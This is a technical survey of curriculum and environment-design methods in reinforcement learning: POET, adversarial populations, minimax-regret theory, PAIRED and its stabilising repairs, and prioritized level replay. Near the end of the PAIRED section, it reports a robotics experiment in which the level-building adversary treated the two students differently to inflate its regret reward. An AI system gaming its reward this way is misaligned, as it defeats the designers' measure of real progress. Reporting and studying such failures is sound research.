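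POET replaces this criterion with a minimum and a maximum score. It was built for a simulated two-legged walker that crosses terrain with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground, and it trains a separate agent for each terrain. It starts with flat ground and then repeats three steps.

1. It creates new terrains by making random changes to existing ones. A terrain can produce offspring only if its own agent scores at least 200.
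2. It trains each agent on its own terrain.
3. It tries agents on one another's terrains, and replaces an agent if another one does better.

Each round of new terrains starts with 512 candidates. POET discards any with a score below 50 or above 300. If too many remain, it admits the ones with the lowest scores. A terrain counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. Because the lower threshold is only 50, POET can admit terrains that no agent has solved yet, provided an agent makes some progress there.

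POET's gradual approach worked better than training agents from scratch on the same terrains. Wang and colleagues trained new agents on three terrains that POET had created and solved. The best scores from five attempts per terrain were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These agents learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling.

POET's thresholds depend on a reward that measures partial progress. *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020) notes that "neither too easy nor too hard" can mean a range of scores because the walker's reward is continuous. In the maze, an agent that almost reaches the goal gets the same 0 as one that never moves. A score of 60 also doesn't show whether the agent will reach 230 with practice or has already done as well as any agent can. Dennis and colleagues add that POET wastes a lot of computation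 creating and testing terrains that it then throws away, and that someone has to choose the thresholds by hand.

### Using several adversaries

An agent can also become too used to one opponent. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary supplies a wind from the north. The robot learns to lean into the wind, and may fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south. They therefore trained each robot against several adversaries, picking one at random for each episode. The adversaries could alter the robot's actions by up to a quarter of the robot's maximum.

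Robots trained against a single adversary did well against it but badly against adversaries from other training runs, while those trained against three did well against both kinds. Training against more adversaries also helped hoppers with unfamiliar combinations of friction, where the average return was 472 after training without an adversary, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. Domain randomization scored 1,636 on that test but only 3,656 on the half-cheetah, compared with 6,406 for training against five adversaries. Extra adversaries made little difference on a four-legged "ant".

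A population of adversaries prevents the student from relying on one opponent's habits, but each adversary still gets its highest reward from an impossible level. To approximate POET, Dennis and colleagues tried a population of three return-minimizing adversaries and three students in their mazes. The students learned to solve mazes about as long as those solved by students trained with domain randomization. The experiment left out POET's score thresholds, so it was not a full test of POET.

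### When minimizing return is sound

If the best possible return is the same in every level, minimizing return and maximizing regret amount to the same thing. Call this best return V. Then

Regret(π, θ) = V − U(π, θ)

so the level with the lowest return is also the level with the highest regret, and a maximin policy is also a minimax-regret policy.

The equivalence weakens gradually. If the best returns in any two levels differ by at most δ, the regret in the lowest-return level is within δ of the highest regret anywhere. This is because, compared with the highest-regret level, the student's return there is no higher and the best return is at most δ lower. This helps explain why bounded adversaries can work in robotics. If a good controller can withstand every permitted push while losing little return, the best return hardly varies and δ is small.

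Minimizing return also makes sense when the designer needs a guaranteed minimum performance, as in some safety-critical uses. Vinitsky and colleagues note that at an equilibrium of the whole game, the agent's policy has a lower bound on its return, but only for disturbances the adversary could produce. For example, an adversary that alters a robot's actions may be unable to imitate a large change in the robot's mass. The guarantee is also useless if the permitted disturbances include one that makes the task impossible.

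In the maze, the best achievable return ranges from 0 when the goal is sealed off to nearly 1 when it is next to the start. So δ is almost as large as the highest possible return, and the equivalence guarantees almost nothing. A teacher for mazes therefore has to compare the student's return with the best policy's return in the same level.

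## Minimax regret as a training objective

Savage's minimax-regret rule picks the policy with the smallest *worst regret*. The regret of policy π in level θ is V(θ) − U(π, θ), where V(θ) is the best return any policy can get in that level and U(π, θ) is the return π gets. The policy's worst regret is its largest regret over all levels in Θ.

### Why sealed mazes no longer pay

A teacher rewarded for regret gains nothing by walling off a maze's goal, because every policy then gets a return of 0, the best possible in that maze, and so has zero regret. If the student instead gets 0.10 in a maze where the best return is 0.80, the regret, and so the teacher's reward, is 0.70.

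Every policy has zero regret on an unsolvable level only if all failures earn the same. If a hopeless attempt wastes energy and earns −1 while standing still earns 0, the attempt has a regret of 1. That is usually small next to the regret of failing where success was possible. In the two payoff tables where maximin and domain randomization failed, minimax regret picks the policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. It picks B in the two-level table, where the worst regret is 1 for B and 100 for A, and A in the five-level table, where the worst regret is 25 for A and 100 for each of the others.

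The rule also doesn't require probabilities. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a robot that falls down stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall has broken either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. The robot can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and check before deciding, which lowers its payoff by 4,999.

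| Action | One broken | Ten broken | Lowest payoff | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | **0** | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | −4,999 | **4,999** |

Under maximin the robot goes back, and under minimax regret it checks. Checking also maximizes the expected payoff if both cases are equally likely. But if the probability of ten broken cupcakes rises to 51%, going back becomes the best action, and if the probability of one broken cupcake rises to 51%, carrying on does. A robot that has no idea which case is more likely therefore can't use expected payoff to choose among these actions.

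Halpern and Leung also discuss a compromise for a decision-maker who knows something about the probabilities but not their exact values. The decision-maker computes each option's expected regret under every distribution that seems possible, then picks the option whose highest expected regret is lowest. If only one distribution seems possible, this is the same as maximizing expected return, as domain randomization does. If every distribution seems possible, it is the same as minimax regret.

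### A guarantee of success

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret favours success whenever success and failure are far enough apart. Their theorem has three conditions.

- **Two classes.** Every return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and the lowest success is above the highest failure.
- **Separation.** The gap between the classes, C = S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread of successes, S_max − S_min, and larger than the spread of failures, F_max − F_min.
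- **A universal policy.** Some policy, call it π*, succeeds in every level where any policy can succeed.

If all of these conditions hold, every minimax-regret policy succeeds in every level where success is possible. The proof compares worst-case regrets with the gap C.

1. In a solvable level, the best return is at most S_max and π* gets at least S_min. The regret of π* there is at most S_max − S_min, which is less than C.
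2. In an unsolvable level, every return is a failure, so the regret of π* is at most F_max − F_min, which is also less than C.
3. The worst regret of π* is therefore less than C. A minimax-regret policy has the smallest worst regret of all, so its worst regret is less than C too.
4. A policy that fails in some solvable level gets at most F_max where the best return is at least S_min. Its regret there is at least C, so it can't be a minimax-regret policy.

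(The last line of the published proof has π* where it needs the failing policy, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

In the five-level table, successes lie between 75 and 100 and failures between −1 and 0, so C is 75. Policy A always succeeds and has a worst regret of 25, while any policy that fails on at least one level has a worst regret of at least 75.

### Where the conditions fail

The maze reward of Dennis and colleagues doesn't satisfy the separation condition. After discounting, an agent that reaches the goal at once gets almost 1, and one that reaches it on the last of 250 steps gets about 0.03. Successful returns therefore span almost the whole range from 0 to 1, while the gap between success and failure is only about 0.03.

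Minimax regret can select a policy that fails. Suppose there are two mazes and only two policies, one hasty and one thorough. In the easy maze, the hasty policy reaches the goal at step 25 for a return of 0.80, and the thorough one reaches it at step 200 for a return of 0.10. In the hard maze, the thorough policy again reaches the goal at step 200, but the hasty one never does.

| Policy | Easy maze | Hard maze | Highest regret |
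|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.80 | 0 | **0.10** |
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The thorough policy always succeeds, but the hasty one is better under minimax regret because being slow in the easy maze causes more regret than failing in the hard one. Even if the agent can choose at random between the two, the mixture with the lowest worst-case regret uses the hasty policy seven times out of eight.

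A designer can fix this by making the reward depend less on speed. If reaching the goal at step M earns 1 − c × M/T, without discounting, successes earn between 1 − c and 1. The spread among successes is c and the gap between failure and the slowest success is 1 − c, so the condition holds when c is below 0.5. In the experiments c was 0.9. The discount factor γ also has to be closer to 1. With γ = 0.995, even a constant reward of 1 for success shrinks to 0.29 by step 250, and it stays above 0.5 only if γ is at least about 0.9973.

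A different problem arises when some failures are much worse than others. In the two-level example, A always gets 0, while B gets 100 in the solvable level and −1 in the impossible one. If attempting the impossible task wrecks the robot, so that B gets −150 there, B's worst regret rises to 150. A's is still 100, so minimax regret now picks A, which never succeeds. That may be the right choice if −150 accurately reflects how bad it is to lose the robot. The theorem is useful only to a designer who cares more about success than about differences in how bad the failures are.

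There may also be no universal policy. In the earlier example of a corridor with the goal hidden at one end, suppose the agent has time to try only one end. Both versions of the level are solvable, but no policy is guaranteed to solve both. If success earns 1 and failure 0, every deterministic policy has a worst regret of 1, including one that never moves, so minimax regret ranks them all equally. Some regret is unavoidable here, and it can make the worst regret of two policies equal even when they perform very differently on all the other levels.

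Finally, the theorem treats a policy as either succeeding or failing in each level. A neural-network policy may reach the goal only half the time, so its expected return falls between the success and failure classes. A weaker guarantee still holds if every success earns 1 and every failure 0. A policy with a worst regret of 0.2 then has a success rate within 0.2 of the best possible in every level, so it succeeds in at least 80% of its attempts in any level that some policy solves reliably. This version is more useful in practice because it also applies to a student whose training stopped before its worst regret reached the minimum.

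### Options that nobody chooses

The classical objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the decision even when that option is not chosen. Suppose policy P gets a return of 0 in level 1 and 10 in level 2, while policy Q gets 8 and 4. The best returns are 8 and 10, so P has a worst regret of 8 and Q has one of 6, and minimax regret selects Q. If a third policy R gets −10 in level 1 and 20 in level 2, the best return in level 2 rises to 20. The worst regrets become 10 for P, 16 for Q and 18 for R, so the choice switches from Q to P.

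| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Highest regret without R | Highest regret with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10 | 8 | **10** |
| Q | 8 | 4 | **6** | 16 |
| R | −10 | 20 | | 18 |

The rule doesn't choose R because R has the highest worst-case regret. But R raises the best return in level 2 from 10 to 20, which increases Q's worst-case regret more than P's, so the rule now chooses P.

The statistician Herman Chernoff called this a very serious objection in 1954. *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) quotes his argument that an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the others. Milnor included this requirement among his axioms for decision rules and called it "row adjunction". Most later writers call it the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

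In reinforcement learning, the available policies depend partly on the size of the network and whether it has memory. A larger network might make a policy like R possible. Nobody would deploy that policy, but its availability would change which of the other policies counts as best.

Manski replies that a decision-maker wants to choose well from the options actually available, so it doesn't matter how the choice would change if the options were different. He adds that Chernoff never showed that minimax regret leads to bad outcomes, and only reported that the choice's dependence on the set of options seemed unreasonable to him. Manski doesn't claim that minimax regret is the best rule. He considers any option rational unless another is at least as good in every state and better in some. His reply is less reassuring to an engineer who retrains an agent with a new network every few months, and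 so does face one set of options after another.

### What independence would cost

A stronger defence is that any rule that avoids the problem must lack some other desirable property. In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) consider rules that meet six basic requirements. For example, duplicating a level must not change how policies are ranked, and a policy with a higher return in every level must rank higher.

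Among these rules, only minimax regret has both of the following properties. Adding a policy that is not uniquely the best in any level doesn't change its ranking of the other policies, and neither does raising every policy's return in one level by the same amount. An added policy changes maximin's choice only if maximin picks that policy, but maximin lacks the second property. Without R, maximin picks Q, whose lowest return is 4, over P, whose lowest return is 0. If both policies' returns in level 1 rise by 10, Q's lowest return is still 4 but P's becomes 10, so maximin switches to P even though the regrets don't change.

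It follows that no rule meeting the six requirements can be immune both to added options and to added amounts. By Puppe and Schlag's results, such a rule would have to be maximin and minimax regret at once. (These results assume that the ranges of possible returns in any two levels overlap, so they don't cover a level space with sealed mazes, where 0 is the only possible return.)

For environment design, immunity to added amounts seems the more valuable of the two. Some mazes allow a return of 0.9 and others only 0.3, for reasons the student can't control, and a rule that attributes such differences to the student's performance will concentrate on the wrong levels. Domain randomization has both kinds of immunity but violates the requirement about duplicate levels. Nordbrock (1974) made a similar point in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listing eight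 desirable properties and noting that none of the commonly used criteria satisfied all of them.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats this dependence on other options as the observable sign of ambiguity, meaning that the decision-maker has no definite probabilities for the states. Someone with definite probabilities can maximize expected utility, and adding options then doesn't change how they rank the existing ones.

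### Fixing the benchmark

The dependence also disappears if the standard of comparison stays fixed. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, distinguish between the options a decision-maker can choose and the options used to compute regret. If the options used to compute regret stay the same, each policy's worst-case regret depends only on its own returns, so adding a new choice can't reverse the order of two old ones.

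Halpern and Leung separate the two because of decisions that unfold over time. A student with an exam in two days may decide to play today and study tomorrow, then put off studying again the next day. Halpern and Leung construct a case in which she procrastinates if she computes regret only against the plans still open to her, but not if she also counts the plans she has already ruled out. They prove that including the ruled-out plans prevents such reversals as long as she learns nothing new. Including them may not be enough if she does learn something, as an agent exploring a maze does at almost every step.

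In a maze, a natural benchmark is the return for walking the shortest path. A path-finding algorithm can compute it, and it doesn't change when the designer enlarges the network. But the designer still has to choose a benchmark, and the choice can change the result. In the two-level example, Q beats P if the best returns are set at 8 and 10, whether or not R is available, but P beats Q if they are set at 8 and 20. The designer has to decide whether 20 is a fair standard for level 2. The shortest path may also be an unfair standard, since only an agent that already knew the map could be sure of taking it.

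### The highest regret may be a bad lesson

The level with the highest regret may be a poor place to practise, even when minimax regret describes the right final policy. An untrained student that never reaches the goal has a regret of V(θ) in every maze. If success always earns 1, however long it takes, the student's regret is 1 in both a maze with a 10-step route and one with a 200-step route. The student may eventually reach the goal by chance in the short maze and learn from it, but in the long one it will probably earn 0 in every episode and learn nothing.

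Dennis and colleagues argue that rewarding speed solves this problem. The best possible return is then higher in easier mazes, so among the mazes the student fails, the easiest have the highest regret. Once the student masters them, their regret falls, and slightly harder mazes become the ones with the most regret. Dennis and colleagues liken these mazes to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond what a learner can already do.

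The argument works for levels the student fails completely, but it doesn't cover levels the student has partly learned. With the maze reward and discounting described earlier, the best return is about 0.92 in a maze with a 10-step route and 0.48 in one with an 80-step route. If the student solves the 10-step maze half the time, always by the shortest route, its regret is 0.46. If it never solves the 80-step maze, its regret is 0.48. A teacher that always supplies the level with the highest regret would choose the 80-step maze. The student gets no reward there, so it learns nothing, its regret doesn't fall, and the teacher supplies the same maze again.

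The separation condition in the success theorem makes this worse. If all failures earn 0, the condition requires the lowest success reward, S_min, to be more than half the highest, S_max. Every solvable level that the student never solves then has higher regret (at least S_min) than any level that it solves half the time at full speed (at most S_max/2). Rewarding speed more strongly would improve the order of the lessons but would remove the guarantee about the final policy.

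How much this matters in training depends on how the teacher estimates regret. Outside simple mazes, V(θ) is seldom known, and the teacher may have to substitute another agent's return. If that agent also fails in the 80-step maze, the estimated regret there is 0, and the teacher has an incentive to propose an easier one.

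## PAIRED: a learned adversary rewarded for regret

Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by replacing the best achievable return with the return of a second agent that trains on the same levels. They call the algorithm Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED).

### Three networks and one estimate

PAIRED trains three neural networks at once. The *protagonist* is the student the designer wants to use after training. The *antagonist* is a second student with the same kind of network. The *adversary* is the teacher, which builds the levels both students play.

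In the maze, the adversary places one object at a time. Its network receives the whole grid, the current step number and 50 random numbers, which let it build a different maze each time. At each step it picks one of 169 tiles. The first pick places the agent, the second places the goal, and the next 50 place walls. Picking an occupied tile for a wall does nothing, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls.

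Both students then play several episodes in the finished maze, and PAIRED estimates the protagonist's regret as

Regret ≈ highest return of the antagonist in any episode − average return of the protagonist

Taking the antagonist's best episode matters when the students are equally good. Suppose both solve a maze half the time and earn 0.92 whenever they do. Their average returns are both 0.46, so comparing averages would give a regret of 0, although the protagonist falls 0.46 short of what is possible. With four episodes each, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, and the estimate averages about 0.40. (In a level with a lot of luck, the best of several episodes can also exceed what any policy could earn on average, and the estimate is then too high.)

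The adversary's reward is the estimated regret. In the basic algorithm, the antagonist is also rewarded for regret, and the protagonist is rewarded for negative regret. Dennis and colleagues also tried giving both students the ordinary maze reward, and the students learned to solve longer mazes. They suspect that regret is a noisy reward for a student because it depends on the other student's performance, which the first student can neither observe nor control. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED as giving both students the ordinary reward.

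### Why the adversary begins with easy mazes

As with exact regret, rewarding speed favours the easiest mazes that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist earns more in them. But a maze that both students fail now earns the adversary nothing. The adversary therefore earns the most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. This gives a gradual curriculum only if the protagonist then learns to solve that maze.

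### When the antagonist and adversary act as a team

Theorem 2 in the PAIRED paper states that the protagonist ends up with a minimax-regret policy if the three networks are in a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and adversary are also *jointly* giving their best response. This means the two couldn't gain by changing both strategies together.

The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as one player, who picks a level and a policy for it. This player's best response to the protagonist is to pick the level where the protagonist's regret is highest and a policy that is optimal there. The difference in returns is then the protagonist's worst-case regret. Because this two-player game is zero-sum, the protagonist's strategy in any equilibrium minimizes its worst-case regret.

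Without the joint condition, the game can settle in a useless state. In one such state, neither student ever moves and the adversary builds a maze with the goal sealed off. The table shows what the adversary and antagonist earn if one or both of them change strategy while the protagonist stays still.

| | Sealed maze | Open maze with a 10-step route |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist stays still | **0** | 0 |
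| Antagonist walks to the goal if it can | 0 | 0.92 |

In the top left, the adversary gains nothing by opening the maze, because the antagonist still doesn't move. Neither the antagonist nor the protagonist gains by learning to walk, because the goal is out of reach. This is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent has learned anything. The joint condition rules it out, since the adversary and antagonist would earn 0.92 by changing together.

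Real networks are unlikely to be at exactly this point, because their random actions occasionally reach an open goal. But if successes are rare enough, they provide almost no training signal. The adversary that went through the grid tile by tile mostly produced impossible mazes at first, and seems to have got stuck this way.

### A weaker guarantee, and what it implies

Appendix D of the PAIRED paper proves that at every Nash equilibrium, with or without the joint condition, the protagonist's return is at least as high as the antagonist's in every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist and reduce the difference between them to zero, so at equilibrium the antagonist can't be ahead in the levels the adversary chooses. If it were ahead in some other level, the adversary would gain by switching to that level.

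This guarantee holds trivially in the useless equilibrium above, because both students earn 0 everywhere. It becomes valuable when the antagonist performs well. Dennis and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable antagonist would give the protagonist a minimax-regret policy, even without coordination.

The copying argument also shows that the conditions of Theorem 2 are hard to meet. At equilibrium, the antagonist's lead over the protagonist can't be above zero, and under the joint condition, this lead equals the protagonist's worst regret. The worst regret must then be zero, so the protagonist must be optimal in every level. No policy achieves this in the mazes, because an agent that sees only 5 by 5 tiles will sometimes take a wrong turn.

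Theorem 2 can apply more widely if the antagonist's policy is allowed to depend on the level, because the protagonist then has no single policy to copy. Dennis and colleagues describe such an antagonist, trained to optimality in one fixed level, when they introduce their regret estimate. But the algorithm they ran uses the same antagonist for all levels, so for the mazes the theorem is better read as a motivation than as a guarantee.

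### The 2020 maze experiments

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a return-minimizing adversary, which they made by removing the antagonist. Under PAIRED, the mazes started with few walls and short routes, and the number of walls and the length of the routes increased during training. Students trained with PAIRED also solved longer mazes than students trained with the other methods.

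The transfer tests used five training runs per method, each with a different random seed, and ten trials per run in each maze. On random mazes with unfamiliar numbers of walls, the return-minimizing adversary did clearly worse than the other two methods at 50 walls. The differences were largest in Labyrinth and Maze, the two hand-built mazes where domain randomization failed every trial.

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
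|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | **40%** | **18%** |
| Return-minimizing adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

In 2020 this was good evidence that regret could produce skills that the other two rules did not, but the experiment was small. Each percentage comes from 50 trials, so 18% is nine successes, and trials from the same training run are not independent. Dennis and colleagues chose the settings for these tests using validation levels that included another maze and labyrinth, so they had some idea of what the students would face. They tuned the return-minimizing adversary in the same way, so the comparison between the two adversaries is fairer than the absolute numbers suggest.

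The transfer tests also used different students from the ones that had solved the longest training mazes. Those students were trained on the ordinary reward, whereas the settings that worked best for transfer used a reward based on regret. The experiments therefore don't show that harder training mazes caused the better transfer, although this is Dennis and colleagues' explanation.

### A weak antagonist hides regret

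The estimate captures regret only to the extent that the antagonist outperforms the protagonist. If the best return in a maze is 0.92 and both students reliably earn 0.30, the true regret is 0.62 but the estimate is 0. The adversary gets no reward for building that maze, even though the protagonist has a lot to learn there. Gur, Jaques and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) that if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary cannot train the protagonist any further.

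Their remedy, Flexible PAIRED, has no permanent antagonist. Whichever student does better in a level counts as the antagonist there, and the adversary earns

max(R₁, R₂) − (R₁ + R₂)/2

where R₁ and R₂ are the two students' returns. This is half the gap between them, whichever one is ahead, so one student can get stuck without ending the curriculum. It doesn't help if both get stuck, because the gap is then zero again.

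Gur and colleagues used PAIRED to train agents that fill in forms and book flights on artificial websites. Their full version also rewards the adversary for building complex sites when the agents succeed, and penalizes it for doing so when they fail. They report that this version significantly outperformed the original PAIRED, with success rates above 80% on some tasks.

In the mazes, however, the original version did better. Dennis and colleagues tested the flexible version and another that drew the antagonist from a larger population, and both solved some trials in Labyrinth and Maze, but less often. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to a loss of coordination, because an adversary can't team up with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing. The two studies used very different tasks, so it remains unclear when a fixed antagonist is better.

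### How training stalls

The adversary has a difficult learning problem. In the maze, it makes 52 placements and then receives a single reward, which doesn't show which placements were responsible. The mazes that earn a high reward also change during training, because a maze that earned one earlier earns nothing once the protagonist has learned to solve it. The two students also need separate training data, amounting to millions of samples according to *Diversity Induced Environment Design via Self-Play* (2023).

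In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined two ways training breaks down. In the first, which they call entropy collapse, the adversary stops experimenting too early. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. In their maze experiments, the adversary's entropy fell sharply during training, and it ended up building nearly empty mazes that taught the students little about getting around walls.

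The second breakdown appeared in a car-racing simulator, where the adversary draws a track by placing 12 control points. Early on, it found tracks that the protagonist drove badly, and the protagonist never recovered. The tracks then became simpler and simpler. After 5 million training steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive plain round tracks, which the antagonist drove easily, although both had trained on the same tracks with the same learning algorithm.

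Here the adversary's preference for easy levels hindered the protagonist. The adversary kept earning a high reward from simple tracks because the protagonist kept failing on them, so the adversary had no incentive to offer anything else.

A third kind of failure can occur when the adversary acts during the episode. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt by Dennis and colleagues to use PAIRED in a robotics simulator, where the adversary could change the resistance of a robot's joint while the robot moved. The adversary seemed to tell the two students apart. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which raised the estimated regret without exposing any real weakness.

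Nobody established how the adversary did this. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the two students may have started to move differently, so that the adversary could tell from the robot's current state which one was in control. The adversary could not treat the students differently in this way in the published hopper experiment, where both received identical torques, or in the maze, where the level is complete before either student enters it.

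### Repairs and what they achieved

Mediratta and colleagues tested three fixes. The simplest was an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied, which they gave to the adversary and both students.

Another fix had the protagonist imitate the antagonist. If the antagonist can already drive the track, the protagonist can learn from its example instead of discovering everything by trial and error. At regular intervals, training added a penalty for the difference between the two students' action probabilities. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitated the protagonist.

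The table shows how the students performed on levels they had not trained on. The racing column gives the average return on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, with ten training runs per method. The maze columns give the average success rate on 12 test mazes, with five runs per method, after training on mazes with either exactly 25 wall placements or a random number from 0 to 60. For comparison, the last row shows methods that store and replay high-scoring random levels, which had overtaken PAIRED by then.

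| Method | Racing | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, 0–60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With one-way imitation | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way imitation | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With entropy bonus and two-way imitation | **641** | 39% | 45% |
| Replay method | 531 | **64%** | **61%** |

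The entropy bonus helped a great deal in all three settings. Imitation was less dependable: two-way imitation produced the best racing result when combined with the bonus, but worsened results in both maze settings. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that in sparse mazes the two students were already about equally good, so the antagonist had nothing to gain from copying.

The third repair replaced the adversary's network with a search procedure that makes random changes to stored levels, while still using the two students to estimate regret. This raised PAIRED's success rate in the 0–60 setting from 21% to 50%, about as much as the entropy bonus did. In a follow-up with ten training runs per method, the search procedure combined with one-way imitation reached 79%, compared with 75% for the replay method ACCEL. But that version has no learned level-builder, so its success is little evidence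 for the original idea of training one.

The maze differences are hard to interpret. ACCEL scored 61% with five training runs and 75% with ten on the same 12 mazes, so a ten-point gap between two methods may be noise. Mediratta and colleagues also tuned their settings on three of the 12 test mazes and three of the 20 test tracks.

The unrepaired PAIRED may also have been a weak baseline. It followed the defaults of a later code library and had no entropy bonus, whereas Dennis and colleagues had used one for the adversary in their 2020 transfer tests. Part of the repair therefore restored a feature of the original. The study's best-supported findings are that PAIRED depends heavily on the entropy bonus and that the best combination of repairs has to be found again for each environment.

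### Learned level-builders since then

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that learned level-builders still produce too little variety. It tested a teacher that, like PAIRED's adversary, completes each maze before the student enters. Over eight training runs, this teacher's students did substantially worse on the test mazes than students trained with any other method in the comparison, including domain randomization. The paper attributes this mainly to a lack of diversity in the mazes, and reports that a high entropy bonus had not fully solved the problem in existing generators. Its own method, DEGen, builds the maze while the student explores, so the teacher receives rewards sooner.

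*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) addresses how slowly the teacher collects training data. The teacher gets one piece of experience each time it chooses a level and observes the effect on the student. The paper trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce artificial examples that the teacher can learn from alongside real ones. Given the teacher's current state and the level parameters it chose, the model refines random noise step by step into a plausible next state.

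A designer can also do without a learned level-builder. *PACE* (2026) presents prioritized level replay as a response to the inefficiency of training an antagonist. This method needs only one student and selects stored levels using a score computed from that student's episodes.

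## Prioritized level replay and ACCEL: searching for high-regret levels

PAIRED has to train a network to build difficult levels. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses a random generator instead. Its method, PLR, records which random levels the student can still learn from and returns to them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes PLR as widely adopted and extended. ACCEL, one of PLR's extensions, also edits stored levels.

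### A new level or an old one

PLR treats the level generator as a black box and needs only an identifier for each level, such as its random seed, and the ability to reload the level. The procedure for each episode has four steps.

1. PLR decides at random whether the student will play a new level or an old one.
2. It draws a new level from the generator, or an old one with the probabilities given below.
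3. The student plays an episode and learns from it.
4. PLR computes a score from that episode and stores it with the level and the episode number.

In practice many levels go through these steps in parallel, as *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out.

If the set of training levels is finite, the chance of a replay equals the share of levels the student has already seen. Once the student has seen 50 of 200 levels, a quarter of the episodes are replays, and once it has seen all 200, every episode is. If the supply is unlimited, PLR keeps a few thousand levels in a *level buffer*. Once the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability, provided the new level's score is higher.

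A level's score should be high when the student would learn a lot from playing it again. Jiang and colleagues gave the student a network that predicts the return from the current position, and they used the average size of its errors over an episode as the score. The network learns to predict the return accurately in mazes that the student always fails, where the return is 0, and in mazes that the student always solves. The errors are largest in mazes that the student solves only some of the time. Later versions use scores meant to estimate regret, with mixed accuracy.

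The replay probability of level i combines its score with the time since the student last played it:

P_replay(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_S(i) + ρ × P_C(i)

P_S(i) = (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

Here rank_i is level i's position when PLR sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and the *temperature* β controls how strongly PLR favors the top ranks. The variable c is the number of episodes so far, and C_i is the episode in which the student last played level i, so c − C_i is the level's *staleness*. The coefficient ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to staleness.

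Suppose the buffer holds three levels, β is 1 and ρ is 0.3. The rank weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 11/6. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the score-based probabilities.

| Score rank | P_S | Episodes since last played | P_C | P_replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 1 | 0.1 | **0.412** |
| 2 | 0.273 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.307 |

The lowest-ranked level overtakes the second because more time has passed since the student last played it. Staleness matters because a level's score reflects how the student performed the last time it played that level. A maze that was far too hard a million steps ago may now be just within the student's ability, and PLR can detect this only by replaying the maze.

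Lower temperatures make the ranking matter much more. At β = 0.1, the value Jiang and colleagues preferred for Procgen, the top-ranked level gets 99.9% of the score-based probability. Without the staleness term, the student would play almost nothing else until that level's score dropped. This may be why they found improvements only when they used both score and staleness.

### The Procgen results

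The first large test used Procgen's 16 games, with 200 training levels per game, 25 million training steps and ten runs per method. The baseline drew uniformly from the 200 levels. With its average test return set to 100, PLR scored 128. UCB-DrAC, then the leading method, trains on altered copies of the game images and scored 130. The two methods combined scored 176.

PLR improved significantly on uniform sampling in 10 of the 16 games, but a few games account for much of the average gain. In BigFish the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, which contributes about 12 of the 28 points, while in Dodgeball it rose from 1.7 to 1.8.

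Jiang and colleagues also tested PLR on grid worlds whose levels are graded by difficulty. PLR had no access to the grades, yet its replay probabilities shifted towards harder levels during training. In the hardest of these environments, training made no useful progress for about the first 4,000 updates, but PLR with 6,000 training levels eventually beat uniform sampling from the full set of roughly 4 billion, over three runs per method.

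These experiments showed that the choice of which levels to train on matters even when the set of levels is fixed. They provided little evidence about regret, since the score wasn't designed to measure it, or about robustness to unusual levels, since the Procgen test levels came from the same generator as the training levels.

### Generators and curators

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* connected PLR to minimax regret. In its framework, *dual curriculum design*, two teachers supply the student's levels. The *generator* creates new levels, and the *curator* picks existing ones to replay.

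| Method | Generator | Curator |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Random | None |
| PAIRED | Learned, rewarded for regret | None |
| PLR | Random | Replays high-scoring levels |
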